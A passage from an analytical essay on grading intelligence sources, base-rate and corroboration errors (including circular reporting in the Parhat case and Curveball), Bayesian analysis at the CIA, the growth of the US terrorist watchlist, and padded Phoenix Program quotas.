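The captains' disagreement about the number matters much less than which of the two readings is used. At 73 percent, the carpenter is probably a member under one reading and almost certainly not a member under the other. The second result is so low because of the base-rate problem. A source with this skill who looked at every adult in the district would pick out 73 members and 2,673 non-members.

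Both readings of the letter B describe real informants, and the grade alone does not show which kind a source is. Someone who attends party meetings and names the people he saw there resembles the track-record case. A hooded informer who has to nod or shake his head as soldiers march a whole village past him is closer to the recognition case.

A good track record can also mislead when the informant moves to a different kind of task. Suppose a source was right 73 percent of the time when he identified prisoners as members. If half of those prisoners really were members, his likelihood ratio was only 2.7. If the police then ask him about ordinary adults in the district, and his skill stays the same, only 2.7 percent of the people he accuses will be members, though his handler could still grade him B in good faith.

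Tucker argues that the number in the grade should supply the missing starting odds. The essay matches source reliability to the probability of the testimony given the hypothesis, and credibility to the probability of the hypothesis before the testimony arrived. Tucker objects that the code lists these two values side by side and never combines them. On average, the captains put a 2 by itself at 79 percent, or odds of about 3.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the B source's recognition ratio of 2.7 gives about 10 to 1, or 91 percent, but the captains gave a B2 report an average of 81 percent.

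However, 79 percent is a very high starting point in a district where 1 adult in 100 is a member, and only strong earlier evidence against the carpenter would justify it. If the handler wrote 2 because the informer is usually right, or because the story sounded like something a party member would do, the starting point is unsound and the 91 percent calculated from it is meaningless.

### The case for keeping the code

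The best argument for keeping the code comes from Samet, who wanted to replace it. He compared how the captains ranked the 25 combinations of A to E and 1 to 5, and found an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They disagreed about how much better a B2 is than a C3, but rarely about which is better. That is enough agreement for deciding which report to read first or which lead to check, but not for a rule that detains people above some level of probability.

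The code is also quick to use. As pangearesearch points out, the whole evaluation fits into two characters, and a handler with forty reports to file will not write a long assessment of each. A shared format also lets allied services exchange reports without first explaining their grading systems.

Grading may be most valuable for lists because it records doubt. A reader who joins the service decades later and cannot ask the handler anything can still see from a D on an old report that the source was doubted. Without the grade, a paper mill's invention and a defector's eyewitness account may look equally credible in the file. In Shawali Khan's case, the collectors had to explain to a court why they had rated a man reliable when they no longer remembered him. A grade written at the time, with a sentence giving the reason, would be better evidence than a declaration written years later.

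### Proposed replacements

Samet proposed giving each report a single number for how likely it is to be true, based on the source's record, other reports and the circumstances. The service would still keep a separate reliability score for each source, perhaps with different scores for different subjects, and revise it as evidence came in. Of the 37 captains, 21 favored a single scale. NATO analysts had already argued in 1970 that a numerical scale would be equally easy to understand across languages and easier to use with computers, so the argument from shared language also supports a numerical scale.

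A number would remove the confusion over what "usually reliable" means, but it would not improve the officer's judgment. Samet acknowledged this and set out the right test, which is that 70 percent of the reports officers rate at 70 percent should turn out to be true. Officers could improve through feedback on their past estimates. A weather forecaster gets that feedback the next day, but a handler who reports that a carpenter belongs to a secret party may never get it. A single number also leaves out the reasons behind it, so if the service later discovers that a source was lying, it has to work out how much of each old estimate depended on him.

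Others would keep two dimensions but define them better. Kelly and colleagues mention a grid by Icard that classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. Separating imprecise sources from dishonest ones would be useful for denunciations. An honest villager who repeats rumors and a neighbor with a grudge could both earn a D under the present code, but an officer should ask the villager where the rumor started and investigate the neighbor's motive.

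*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) offers a formal procedure that starts with the message's credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. It justifies this order partly by evidence that people treat credibility as more important. Samet's captains did, but the people in the 2025 experiments mostly gave the two equal weight. Even if officers do put credibility first, that does not show that they should, especially when they judge a message credible mainly because it matches what they already thought.

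Irwin and Mandel suggested a list of questions for analysts to ask about a source, including what motivates him, what he expected to see, and what he thinks the service wants to hear. This would be slower than writing a two-character grade, but it addresses the grudges, rewards and coercion that produce false names. It would also help against an opponent who, as Tucker notes, can build up a source's record with true but unimportant information and then use that record to pass on one damaging lie. A handler who grades only past performance will give the lie a B or an A, but one who asks who would benefit from the named person's arrest has some chance of catching it.

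Any replacement system will also be subject to the incentives that may have produced so many B2 grades. If officers choose B2 because it is the easiest grade to defend, many will write "75 percent" for the same reason. Their superiors could discourage this by checking old estimates against later evidence and by not punishing officers who admit they have no idea whether a report is true.

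## Combining reports: when corroboration is real

A grade describes one report, but the decision to list someone usually rests on several. Whether those reports share a source can matter more than how an officer grades any of them. The court left that question open in Shawali Khan's case.

### Independent reports and copies

A single report multiplies the odds that an accusation is true by the report's likelihood ratio. If several reports are independent, the analyst keeps multiplying:

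odds after three reports = L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × odds before the reports.

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 adults in a town, or 1 in 200, belong to an underground party. Before any reports, the odds that a given adult is a member are 1 to 199. Three sources then name a baker, and each source is five times as likely to name a member as a non-member. The first report raises the chance that the baker is a member to about 2.5 percent, the second to 11 percent and the third to 39 percent. He is still probably not a member, but the three reports together have multiplied the odds that he is by 125.

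If the second and third sources only repeated what the first had told them, they would have named the baker whether or not he was a member. Each of their reports then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that he was a member stays at 2.5 percent. An analyst who treated the copies as independent reports would overstate that chance about sixteenfold.

Reports count as independent here even if they tend to agree, as long as they do so only because they are true. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of the Soviet army canceling all leave while Moscow recalls its diplomats from the United States. The two events would tend to happen together only because war was coming, so an analyst estimating the chance of war can count both in full.

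The trouble starts when something other than the truth of the accusation connects the reports. To check for this, the analyst can suppose that the baker is innocent and ask whether one source's naming him would make it more likely that another source names him too. It would if the sources talk to each other. It would also if the baker has several enemies, or if one interrogator with a theory questioned both sources. The analyst should then ask the same question supposing that he is guilty. If the answer is yes in either case, the second report needs a new likelihood ratio that takes the first into account:

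L₂ = P(second report | guilty, first report) ÷ P(second report | innocent, first report).

This is occasionally higher than the original ratio. Edwards imagines a murder suspect who is left-handed and a fatal blow that came from behind and to the left. Together these facts count for more than they would separately. Informants, though, are usually connected by gossip, shared grudges and shared questioners, which lower the ratio.

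Most real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. Suppose each source, working independently, would name half of the members and a tenth of the non-members, a likelihood ratio of 5. If each later source has a chance *c* of repeating a name already going around, his likelihood ratio for that name is (*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*)) ÷ (*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that a later source is repeating the name | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Chance the baker is a member after three reports |
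|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 39 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.9 | 17 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.1 | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 4.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 2.5 percent |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes more than half of the final probability. Copying weakens the evidence more when sources name people rarely. If each source would name only 5 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, the ratio is still 5, but a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the ratio for each later report to about 1.3. When two informants name the same obscure man, the analyst has to rule out copying before giving the match much weight, because copying easily explains a match that would hardly ever happen by chance.

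### The three-report rule

The Phoenix Program required three separate reports from different agencies, which is a sensible defense against isolated errors. Under this rule, a villager with a grudge cannot get a neighbor arrested by a single accusation, and neither can an informer who sells an invented story to one agency.

The rule works well in the example town if there are exactly three sources and they are independent. Each source would name 25 members and 995 non-members, but all three would agree on only about 6 members and 10 non-members. The police would miss most of the party but avoid nearly all the wrongful arrests they might have made using one source. If the second and third sources merely repeat the first, however, all 25 members and all 995 non-members satisfy the rule, and the paperwork looks the same as it would if the sources were independent.

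Requiring reports from different agencies helps only if the agencies have different sources. An informer can sell one story to both the police and the army, and a district official can pass one rumor to both. Phoenix may have made this more likely, because it was meant to get agencies to share what they knew. A police report could reach an army file, and an army officer could later summarize that file in what looked like a new report. This is circular reporting, in which one claim arrives through several channels and the service counts it more than once. If nobody records where the claims began, an official applying the rule can count documents but not sources, and a suspect marked "confirmed" in the Phoenix database could have been confirmed on one person's word.

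Even when sources are independent, the rule is also flawed because it ignores how many of them did not name the person. Suppose the town has ten independent sources of the same quality, and the police list everyone named by at least three of them. The list would include 47 of the 50 members but also about 700 innocent people, so only about 6 percent of the people listed would be members. If three sources accuse the baker and the other seven, who were equally able to judge, do not, the chance that he is a member is about 1 percent.

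To apply the rule properly, an agency would have to record who first made each claim, how that person knew, and who passed it on. Agencies have good reasons to hide informers' names from each other, but they could give each informer one code number that every agency uses, so that an analyst could spot a duplicate without learning who the informer was. This would catch the simplest kind of double counting, where one informer reports to several agencies, but not an informer who works through friends or two informers who heard the same rumor.

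### Parhat's three documents

The US government made the three-report argument in *Parhat v. Gates*. Huzaifa Parhat had lived at a Uighur camp in Afghanistan. The government argued that a leader of the East Turkistan Islamic Movement ran the camp, that the group was associated with al Qaeda and the Taliban, and that it was fighting the United States or its allies. The main evidence about the group's ties and activities came from four intelligence documents, one from the State Department and three from parts of the Defense Department.

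Garland found that the documents described events as having "reportedly" happened, or as things that "may" be true, and almost never identified who had reported them. They also left out the underlying reports and any assessment of their reliability. The military tribunal that classified Parhat therefore had neither of the Admiralty Code's ratings, the letter for the reliability of the source and the number for the credibility of the information.

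The government's lawyers argued that several of the assertions were reliable because they appeared in at least three different documents. Garland quoted the Bellman in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, who declares that whatever he says three times is true, and wrote that an allegation was not true just because the government had "said it thrice". Many of the assertions used identical wording, which suggested that later documents were citing earlier ones and that everything might come from a single source. Parhat argued credibly that for some assertions this source was the Chinese government, which he had fled and which might not be objective about Uighurs.

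Other assertions may have come from Uighur detainees who had no first-hand knowledge. Garland suggested that report writers could have turned such men's speculation into certainty by repeating it. Three of the documents cited one unnamed Uighur detainee at Guantánamo in almost identical language, but the government did not give the tribunal the report of his interview. The documents described the group as a whole, so his statement could count against any man the government tied to it. If he was wrong, all of those men's files would contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

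The tribunal's own decision shows how doubt can disappear when a claim is restated. The tribunal wrote in its reasons that Parhat was "said to be" affiliated with the group and that Osama bin Laden and the Taliban had "apparently" helped to fund the camp. On the cover sheet, it stated the affiliation and the group's association with al Qaeda and the Taliban as facts.

The tribunal also lacked contrary evidence. The government relied on an interview in which another detainee said a camp leader had told him that the Taliban provided the camp. Parhat's lawyers pointed to evidence from a different detainee's hearing, which Parhat's tribunal had not seen, that the camp existed before the Taliban took power. In the two instances where the tribunal could compare the documents with outside information, it questioned one statement and doubted the truth of the other. That result is hardly reassuring,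 though two statements are too few to estimate an error rate.

As a last resort, the government argued that the two departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. Garland thought this came close to arguing that "whatever the government says must be treated as true". The court required evidence in a form that let the tribunal and the judges assess its reliability. It did not find the allegations false or require the government to name its informants. The government did more to meet the requirement for assessable evidence in Khan's case three years later.

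### One informant, several agencies

An informant code-named Curveball said he had worked as a chemical engineer in support of Iraq's biological weapons program. He had fabricated his claims, and Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that significant evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on them. German intelligence had questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated it to other American agencies. This added official senders but no new witnesses, so two agencies might have agreed about the program only because both had received his account.

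Curveball's story concerned weapons, but an accusation against a person can spread the same way. Allied services often conceal where a report came from, so the receiving service may not know that it already has the same claim from the same source by another route. Asking more allies would then produce more agreement but no new evidence.

### Having a computer combine the evidence

Psychologists in the 1960s worried about the opposite mistake, that people learn too little from evidence. In one experiment by Phillips and Edwards, students drew poker chips from a bag and estimated the chance that it held mostly blue ones. Even when the draws justified near certainty, they typically answered 80 to 90 percent. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed that people judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and a computer multiply the ratios. He called this probabilistic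 information processing.

To test the idea, Edwards's team invented a history of the world up to 1975 and taught it to 34 students selected by a difficult exam. The students worked through 18 sequences of 60 items from radar, spies and satellites, comparing five possible wars with continued peace. One group gave likelihood ratios for each item and never saw the running total. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads and stated their conclusions as odds, as probabilities or as a fair price for insurance against each war. The insurance method was meant to resemble how intelligence staffs already worked.

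The groups broadly agreed on which outcome the evidence favored, but the computer's conclusions were much stronger. When it gave odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a war, the group estimating odds typically gave about 4 to 1 and the insurance group about 2 to 1. Edwards concluded that the new system was at least twice as efficient as its closest competitor.

Stronger conclusions are not necessarily more accurate, and the invented crises had no right answers to check them against. A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips did have right answers, and its computer-combined estimates came roughly as close to the ideal as Edwards had hoped. But in the larger experiment the team had deliberately kept the items unrelated to avoid problems with dependence, so multiplication was appropriate and the students' caution wasted information. In a file full of repeated rumors, the cautious reader could easily be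 closer to the truth. If three copied reports name the baker, a person who puts the chance at 5 percent does better than a computer that treats them as independent and arrives at 39 percent.

In a follow-up with 11 of the students, some could now see the computer's running total while they judged each new item. Their combined conclusions were noticeably weaker, and Edwards suspected that they were partly adjusting their ratios to produce the total they wanted. An officer who reads a suspect's whole file before grading a new report could similarly adjust the grade up or down to reach the conclusion they want. It would be better for someone who doesn't know how the case stands to judge the report first.

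Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 soldiers trained in reading aerial images reports from sources whose reliability they knew. The soldiers were generally too cautious, but they tended to be overconfident at the lowest level of reliability. They seemed to judge how strong the evidence would be if the report were true and then multiply that by the source's reliability, which reduces it too little. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening under one hypothesis and a 10 percent chance under the other, and the source reports correctly 60 percent of the time whether or not the event happened. Multiplying the event's likelihood ratio of 9 by 0.6 gives 5.4, but the correct ratio for the report is only 1.4. List programs depend heavily on weak sources, so this error may matter more to them than excessive caution does.

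### The CIA's trial and what it ran into

The CIA tried Edwards's approach in 1967 by replaying the months before the Cuban missile crisis. According to Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, the analysts set the odds for January 1962 at ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence brought the odds to three to one against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. This would have been a useful warning, but the analysts chose their numbers five years later, when they knew about the missiles.

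The hardest technical problem was deciding what to count. An analyst who multiplied once for every report would give the most weight to whatever people talked about most. The team therefore treated several reports of one event as one piece of evidence, and let the number of reports affect only their estimate of whether the event had happened. For example, they would count a series of broadcasts on one propaganda theme once. This rule is better than counting each report separately because the analyst must ask what the reports have in common before combining them.

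The team also had to deal with reports from refugees and agents who said they had seen missiles. More than 200 had come in by 1962, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Analysts could hardly rate the reports' credibility without first deciding whether the missiles were there, which was the question they were trying to answer. Zlotnick suggested asking instead how much more likely such reports would be if the Soviets were about to ship missiles than if they were not. An analyst weighing denunciations can likewise ask how many accusations an innocent man with this many enemies would attract while the police are offering a reward, and whether the actual number is higher.

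Merging the reports left few pieces of evidence, so the final odds depended heavily on the starting odds, which were partly a guess. Zlotnick recommended repeating the calculation with different numbers to see whether the conclusion changed. A list program that merged its duplicates would have the same problem, because many entries would rest on one or two claims and their credibility would depend largely on the base rate.

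The method seems to have remained a side project at the CIA. Zlotnick later described several obstacles in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts disliked putting numbers on their judgments and disagreed about which numbers to use. Old evidence lost its value as governments changed their minds. The agency mainly wanted warning of surprises, which were too rare to show quickly whether the method worked. Analysts' opinions of a report's accuracy still depended on what they already believed about the question. Multiplication could not fix that, and Zlotnick acknowledged that much of the difficulty lay in judging individual items, not in combining them. CIA analysts also applied the method to the Middle East and admitted to "many limitations" in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*.

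US intelligence agencies today more prominently promote the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique developed by CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst using it draws up a table of evidence and hypotheses, rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and adds up the inconsistencies. Karvetski and Mandel tested it on 227 Canadian graduates, who used background checks and reports from two informants with Admiralty Code grades to judge whether suspects were gang members. Those who used the technique reasoned no more consistently than those who used no technique.

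The technique also gives no guidance on evidence that is not independent. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using the technique tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate pieces of evidence. They did this even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Warning analysts that two reports overlap may therefore not be enough, and merging the reports before anyone rates them may be safer.

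## Entry thresholds and why lists grow

An analyst who combines reports correctly still gets only a probability that the person belongs to the category. An official has to decide how high that probability must be before the name goes on the list. The Phoenix Program required three reports. The US terrorist watchlist requires "reasonable suspicion", which has no numerical threshold.

### The price of a looser rule

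Suppose a country has one million adults, 1,000 of whom belong to a violent organization. The police use a rule that catches 90 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Then one of the 100 members they missed carries out an attack, and they loosen the rule so that it catches 95 percent of members and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule | Added by loosening |
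|---|---|---|---|
| Members listed | 900 | 950 | 50 |
| Non-members listed | 9,990 | 29,970 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 8.3 percent | 3.1 percent | 0.25 percent |

The fall in precision from 8 to 3 percent understates how inaccurate the new entries are, because the original entries raise the average. The new entries include about 400 innocent people for every member.

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the harm of leaving a member off the list and *W* the harm of listing someone who is not a member. Listing a person who has probability *p* of being a member reduces the expected harm if

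*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which is the same as requiring the odds of membership to exceed *W* ÷ *M*. The looser rule is therefore an improvement only if missing a member is at least 400 times as bad as wrongly listing someone.

### When a low threshold is right

A ratio of 400 is not absurd for a list that leads only to extra questions. Russ Travers, who helped create the US watchlist, told CBS News (2023) that being on it "doesn't mean they're a terrorist", only that some agency thought the person needed "a closer look". If a closer look takes half an hour, questioning 400 innocent travelers takes 200 hours of their time. Preventing one bombing would justify far more than that, but most members of a violent organization will never plant a bomb, and questioning will not stop everyone who would.

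A low threshold also makes sense if a better test follows. Suppose officers question everyone on the looser list and afterwards still suspect 90 percent of the members and 1 percent of the others. That leaves 855 members and about 300 innocent people, a precision of 74 percent. But this works only if the questioning produces new evidence. If an officer stays suspicious because the person is on a terrorist list, the questioning has added nothing to the original accusation.

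### Blame for omissions

The formula counts harm to everyone, but the official deciding on a nomination also has a career to think about. If the official rejects a name and that person later attacks, investigators will find the rejected nomination, whereas probably nobody will ever know if the official lists an innocent person. According to GAO's August 2025 report *Terrorist Watchlist*, the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, so the people on it are typically unaware of it. An innocent person who is listed and never attacks anyone may even look like a success for the list.

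Suppose missing a member really is 100 times as bad as a wrongful listing. The right threshold is then odds of 1 to 100, and the police should have kept the strict rule. Now suppose the official bears the full harm of missing a member but only a tenth of the harm of a wrongful listing. The threshold drops to 1 to 1,000. In this country, the odds that a randomly chosen adult is a member are 1 to 999, so the official would have reason to list people at random. This can happen without malice or incompetence if missing a member hurts the official's career more than a wrongful listing does.

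Real officials don't go that far, since written standards require some evidence and every extra name gives screeners more work. But they have often faced outside pressure to add names. In *Watching the Watchlist*, his 2007 testimony to the Senate, the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, warned that even one omitted terrorist or one inaccurate record could have "enormous consequences". He also warned that bad records could get innocent people stopped or detained, but a single case of that rarely leads to a Senate hearing. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009, agencies changed their watchlist practices, and in 2012 GAO was still urging them to routinely assess the effects of those changes.

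Officials can also take credit for adding names to a list, while it would be much harder to win credit for leaving names off. In December 2025 Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), told a House committee that the government had put about 35,000 "narco-terrorists" on the watchlist. In his testimony, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as *President Trump's Leadership Stops Terrorists* (2025), Kent presented this as an achievement and accused the previous administration of letting in some 18,000 known or suspected terrorists.

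The No Fly List is a partial exception. People on it are more likely to find out they are listed, because airlines refuse to let them board. Fine reported that by 2007 officials had finished a special review that shortened the list. Complaints may not have caused that review, but one would expect a shorter list where wrongful listings are visible.

### Databases make adding easy

Some scholars put more weight on the technology. Jutta Weber's *Keep adding* (2016), a study of the database behind US drone strikes, connects the growth of kill lists to the open-ended way databases collect and recombine data. Marieke de Goede and Gavin Sullivan, in *The politics of security lists* (2016), argue that listing helps determine who counts as a threat, so a list is not a neutral record.

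Another record costs almost nothing to store and might match something later, while deleting one requires somebody willing to say that it will never matter. This practical reason for keeping records is hard to separate from the fear of blame, since both would make a list grow. But cheap storage should also increase the number of records per person, as happened with the US watchlist. Fine reported about 225,000 records on 170,000 people in July 2004, and 724,442 records on about 300,000 people in April 2007. The number of records more than tripled, while the number of people did not quite double. By April 2007 the database was growing by more than 20,000 records a month, but the number of people had risen by an average of only about 4,000 a month since July 2004.

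### The watchlist's standard and its exceptions

To list someone as a known or suspected terrorist, a US agency must have specific information that, taken as a whole, creates a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. That involvement can be past, present or intended, and it includes preparing for terrorism or aiding it, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a January report on how police use the list. The nomination must also include enough identifying details for screeners to recognize the person. The nominating agency reviews the case first, then either NCTC or the FBI, and finally the FBI-run center that keeps the list.

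The entry rules sensibly vary with the consequences of being listed. The table shows how they apply to US citizens and permanent residents, as GAO described them in 2025.

| Part of the watchlist | Who qualifies | What may happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People under reasonable suspicion who also pose a threat to aircraft, the US homeland or US government facilities abroad, or who threaten violent terrorism and are capable of it | They cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
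| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | People under reasonable suspicion; the Selectee List has further, undisclosed criteria | They get extra airport screening, and an air marshal may join the flight |
| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | People under reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist Exceptions | People connected to known or suspected terrorists who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard | Citizens may lose expedited airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

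The exceptions let a list grow without anyone breaking its rules. An agency that cannot establish reasonable suspicion of a man may still be able to list him because of his brother. Records added under the exceptions went to the Departments of Homeland Security and State for immigration and visa screening. The Transportation Security Administration now also uses them to check applicants for transport credentials and faster airport screening, and agencies can approve further uses.

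The agencies contributing to the watchlist also worked with "different definitions of what it means to be a terrorist", according to Leonard Boyle, then the director of the center that kept the list, in Route Fifty's *Watch list hobbled by data errors*. Merging their lists without applying a common standard lets in anyone who met the loosest definition. It also tends to accumulate mistakes, because a well-known terrorist probably appears on several of the old lists but adds only one person to the merged list, while each person listed by mistake may appear on only one old list and so adds another. Route Fifty reported that staff had combed through much of the inherited data for errors, including "poison-pen" entries, so malicious accusations had evidently made it into the national database. The staff decided that 2,118 of the 2,682 records in one stray batch should not have been on any watchlist.

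### How many people are on it

The center does not publish the size of the watchlist, and the available figures count different things. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put the number of people on the list at more than one million, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

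| Date | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 people | CBS News |
| April 2007 | 724,442 records, about 300,000 people | Fine |
| 2017 | 1.16 million people | CBS News |
| November 2022 | about 1.8 million names | Senate committee, via CBS News |
| End of 2023 | about 2 million people | CBS News |
| January 2025 | more than 1 million people | Oversight board, via Just Security |

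The higher figures more likely count records than people, because the list is unlikely to have lost almost half its people in a year. The Senate committee said the list had grown from 150,000 names in 2004, but Fine gave 150,000 as the number of *records* in April 2004. The same confusion could easily have affected the figure of 2 million.

If the board's figure is right, the list included a little over a million people in early 2025 and had grown little, if at all, since 2017. That counts against the idea that lists always grow. It might also mean that the growth was happening in the more permissive, classified NCTC database that supplies the watchlist's names on international terrorism. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

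### A wider meaning of "terrorist"

In February 2025 the Trump administration began to designate Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organizations, a label previously used for groups such as al Qaeda that use violence for political ends (Verza, 2026). By the end of 2025 it had added 25 groups of all kinds, more than any previous administration had added in four years (The Washington Times, 2025). The number of Latin American and Caribbean groups had reached 22 by November 2026 (KRGV, 2026). In March 2025 the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the watchlist, also changed its name to the Threat Screening Center.

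Watchlist matches rose sharply as a result. Border officers averaged about 360 a year during Trump's first term, according to The Washington Times. They recorded 416 in May 2025 alone and 957 that September, 922 of them at legal crossings from Mexico. Rodney Scott, the head of Customs and Border Protection, said this was "not a surge in new threats" but the result of labeling dangerous people properly. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, projected 12,292 matches for 2026, about 16 times as many as in any year of the Biden administration.

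Officials have given different totals for the new names. Kent said 35,000 in December 2025. Fox News later reported that NCTC had added more than 85,000 identities during 2025. That figure may refer to a database that feeds the watchlist, since the article describes additions to one. But the article also quotes an official who said that these people were on the watchlist itself. The same official said that fewer than five "traditional terrorists" had tried to enter the country.

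Scott's defense has some force, since the cartels kill many people and a government may reasonably want to stop their members at the border. But Tricia Bacon, a professor at American University, told The Washington Times that the government had tracked cartel members as transnational criminals before the designations, so officers should have flagged them anyway, though not necessarily through the terrorist watchlist. Much of the increase may therefore have come from moving people between lists.

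A small change in how officials define association with a cartel could add far more names to the watchlist than a small change in how much evidence they require. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice suspected that the border figures included people with very weak connections, such as relatives of members or families whom a cartel had forced to pay. She noted that the government has used a "three-hops" rule elsewhere, which reaches associates of associates of associates. If everyone has 50 associates and none of them overlap, three hops from one cartel member reach about 127,000 people. Real social circles overlap a great deal, so the real number would be smaller, and there is no public evidence that the watchlist uses this rule for cartels.

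None of this is necessarily list inflation in the strict sense, since the new entries may meet the new criteria. An auditor who checked each entry against the current rule could find no errors, even though being on the list no longer meant what it did before.

### The disputed immigration lists

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may be building lists of its own. *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes a contractor's advertisement for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting ICE. The analyst would nominate people for a watchlist and review earlier nominations. Klippenstein had also reported, partly from unnamed sources, that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, kept several lists with code names such as Sparta and Reaper.

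The government denies keeping a list of domestic opponents. In a recording from Maine, a federal agent told a protester who was filming him that "we have a nice little database" and that the protester was now considered a domestic terrorist. A DHS spokesperson later said that the department ran no database of domestic terrorists, and ICE's acting director told Congress that there was no database for tracking US citizens.

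The advertisement is good evidence that ICE has people working on watchlists, but it does not show that they list protesters. Klippenstein concedes that the job might concern only criminals, and the analyst might be nominating people for the existing federal watchlist. The agent in Maine could have been bluffing. But both denials are narrow enough to be consistent with a list of noncitizens, and Klippenstein's sources said that officials avoid calling their systems "watchlists".

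### Using a screening list to arrest people

Reusing a list for a harsher purpose changes which entries belong on it. Suppose the threshold for the looser list of 30,920 people, odds of 1 to 400, was right for half an hour of questioning, and the police then decide to detain everyone on it for three weeks, about 1,000 times as long. If the harm to an innocent person grows in proportion, the threshold should rise to odds of 2.5 to 1, or a 71 percent chance of membership. Detaining a member might also prevent ten times as much harm as questioning one, which would lower the threshold to 20 percent. The average person on the list has a 3 percent chance of being a member, well below either threshold for detention.

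The analyst who nominated these people judged only whether they should be asked a few questions, and may have done nothing wrong. The mistake comes later, when someone else treats that judgment as grounds for detention.

The US system has some protection against this. According to Fine, each record carries a code that shows police whether there is a warrant for the person, some other basis to detain them, or only an interest in learning more about them. An officer who follows the codes will not arrest someone merely for being listed. But duplicate records sometimes carried conflicting instructions. Police also do not always know the rules, and the FBI had not made sure that police departments knew its watchlist policies. The information is for "screening purposes only", according to GAO, yet officers routinely check it at traffic stops.

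Officials now openly credit the watchlist with arrests. In another release, ODNI said that NCTC's watchlisting and screening had "directly supported" the detention, arrest and pending deportation of cartel and gang members. One of its examples was a man arrested in July 2025 after entering the country illegally. In such a case, the list may only have helped officers find someone they already had grounds to arrest. The claim that the government "denied access" to 10,000 people is harder to assess, because the official who made it to Fox News combined visa revocations, arrests, deportations and investigations, even though revoking a visa and jailing someone require very different amounts of evidence.

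Verza reported that the cartel strategy served as a pretext for dozens of attacks that killed more than 200 people on boats allegedly carrying "narcoterrorists". The attacks relied on the designation of groups as terrorist, and Verza does not connect them to individual watchlist entries.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* concluded that it was unclear how widely the watchlist circulated outside the federal government. An analyst deciding whether a weak case justifies a closer look therefore cannot know everything the entry might lead to.

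## Quotas, rewards and padded results

A service that acts on its list usually has to report results, and the easiest results to count are people arrested, killed or persuaded to defect. Once superiors set a target for that count, their officers have a reason to reach it even if they can't find enough real members.

Suppose headquarters orders the police in one district to report 1,000 members of an underground party in a year, but the police can identify only 600. If they report 1,000 anyway, at least 40 percent of the reports are padding, and more if they miss any of the 600. If the party shrinks and the police can identify only 400 members the next year, but the target stays at 1,000, at least 60 percent of a full report is padding.

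The police have several ways to fill the gap.

| Way to pad | What the police do | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invent names | Report people who do not exist | Ask to see the prisoner or the body |
| Lower the rank | Report a farmer who paid the party's taxes as one of its officials | Compare the file with a written list of party posts |
| Relabel the dead | Report people who died in a battle or air strike as party members | Look for a file on the person that is older than the death |
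| Count one person twice | Report the same person under two spellings, or after two arrests | Match fingerprints or photographs |
| Arrest and release | Arrest somebody, report it, and let them go | Follow each prisoner through to a sentence |

Some of these methods do much more harm than others. An invented name corrupts the files but puts nobody in prison. A check can therefore make things worse. If headquarters counts only prisoners and bodies, officers who used to invent members have a reason to arrest or kill real people instead. The Soviet execution quotas of 1937–38 created the same incentive, since an officer who shot an innocent person to fill a quota could truthfully report an execution.

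Targets can also make people work harder. Suppose that without a target the police would have reported 500 people, 450 of them members. With the target they find 600 members and pad the report to 1,000. They catch a third more members, but precision falls from 90 to 60 percent. Of the 500 people the target added, 150 were members and 350 were not, so the district could be cited both for and against the quota.

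### The Phoenix targets

The Phoenix Program set its targets in "neutralizations", so deaths, captures and defections all counted. The CIA briefing prepared for William Colby in 1973 attributed the quotas to the South Vietnamese, who wanted "a real push against the infrastructure". Officials based each area's goal on the estimated strength of the communist underground there, local security and what government forces could do.

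The program's goal for 1968 was 12,000. By the end of October it had counted 11,066, according to the CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (1968). The assessment conceded that nobody could tell whether this number reflected the underground's real losses, partly because nobody knew what had happened to most of the captives.

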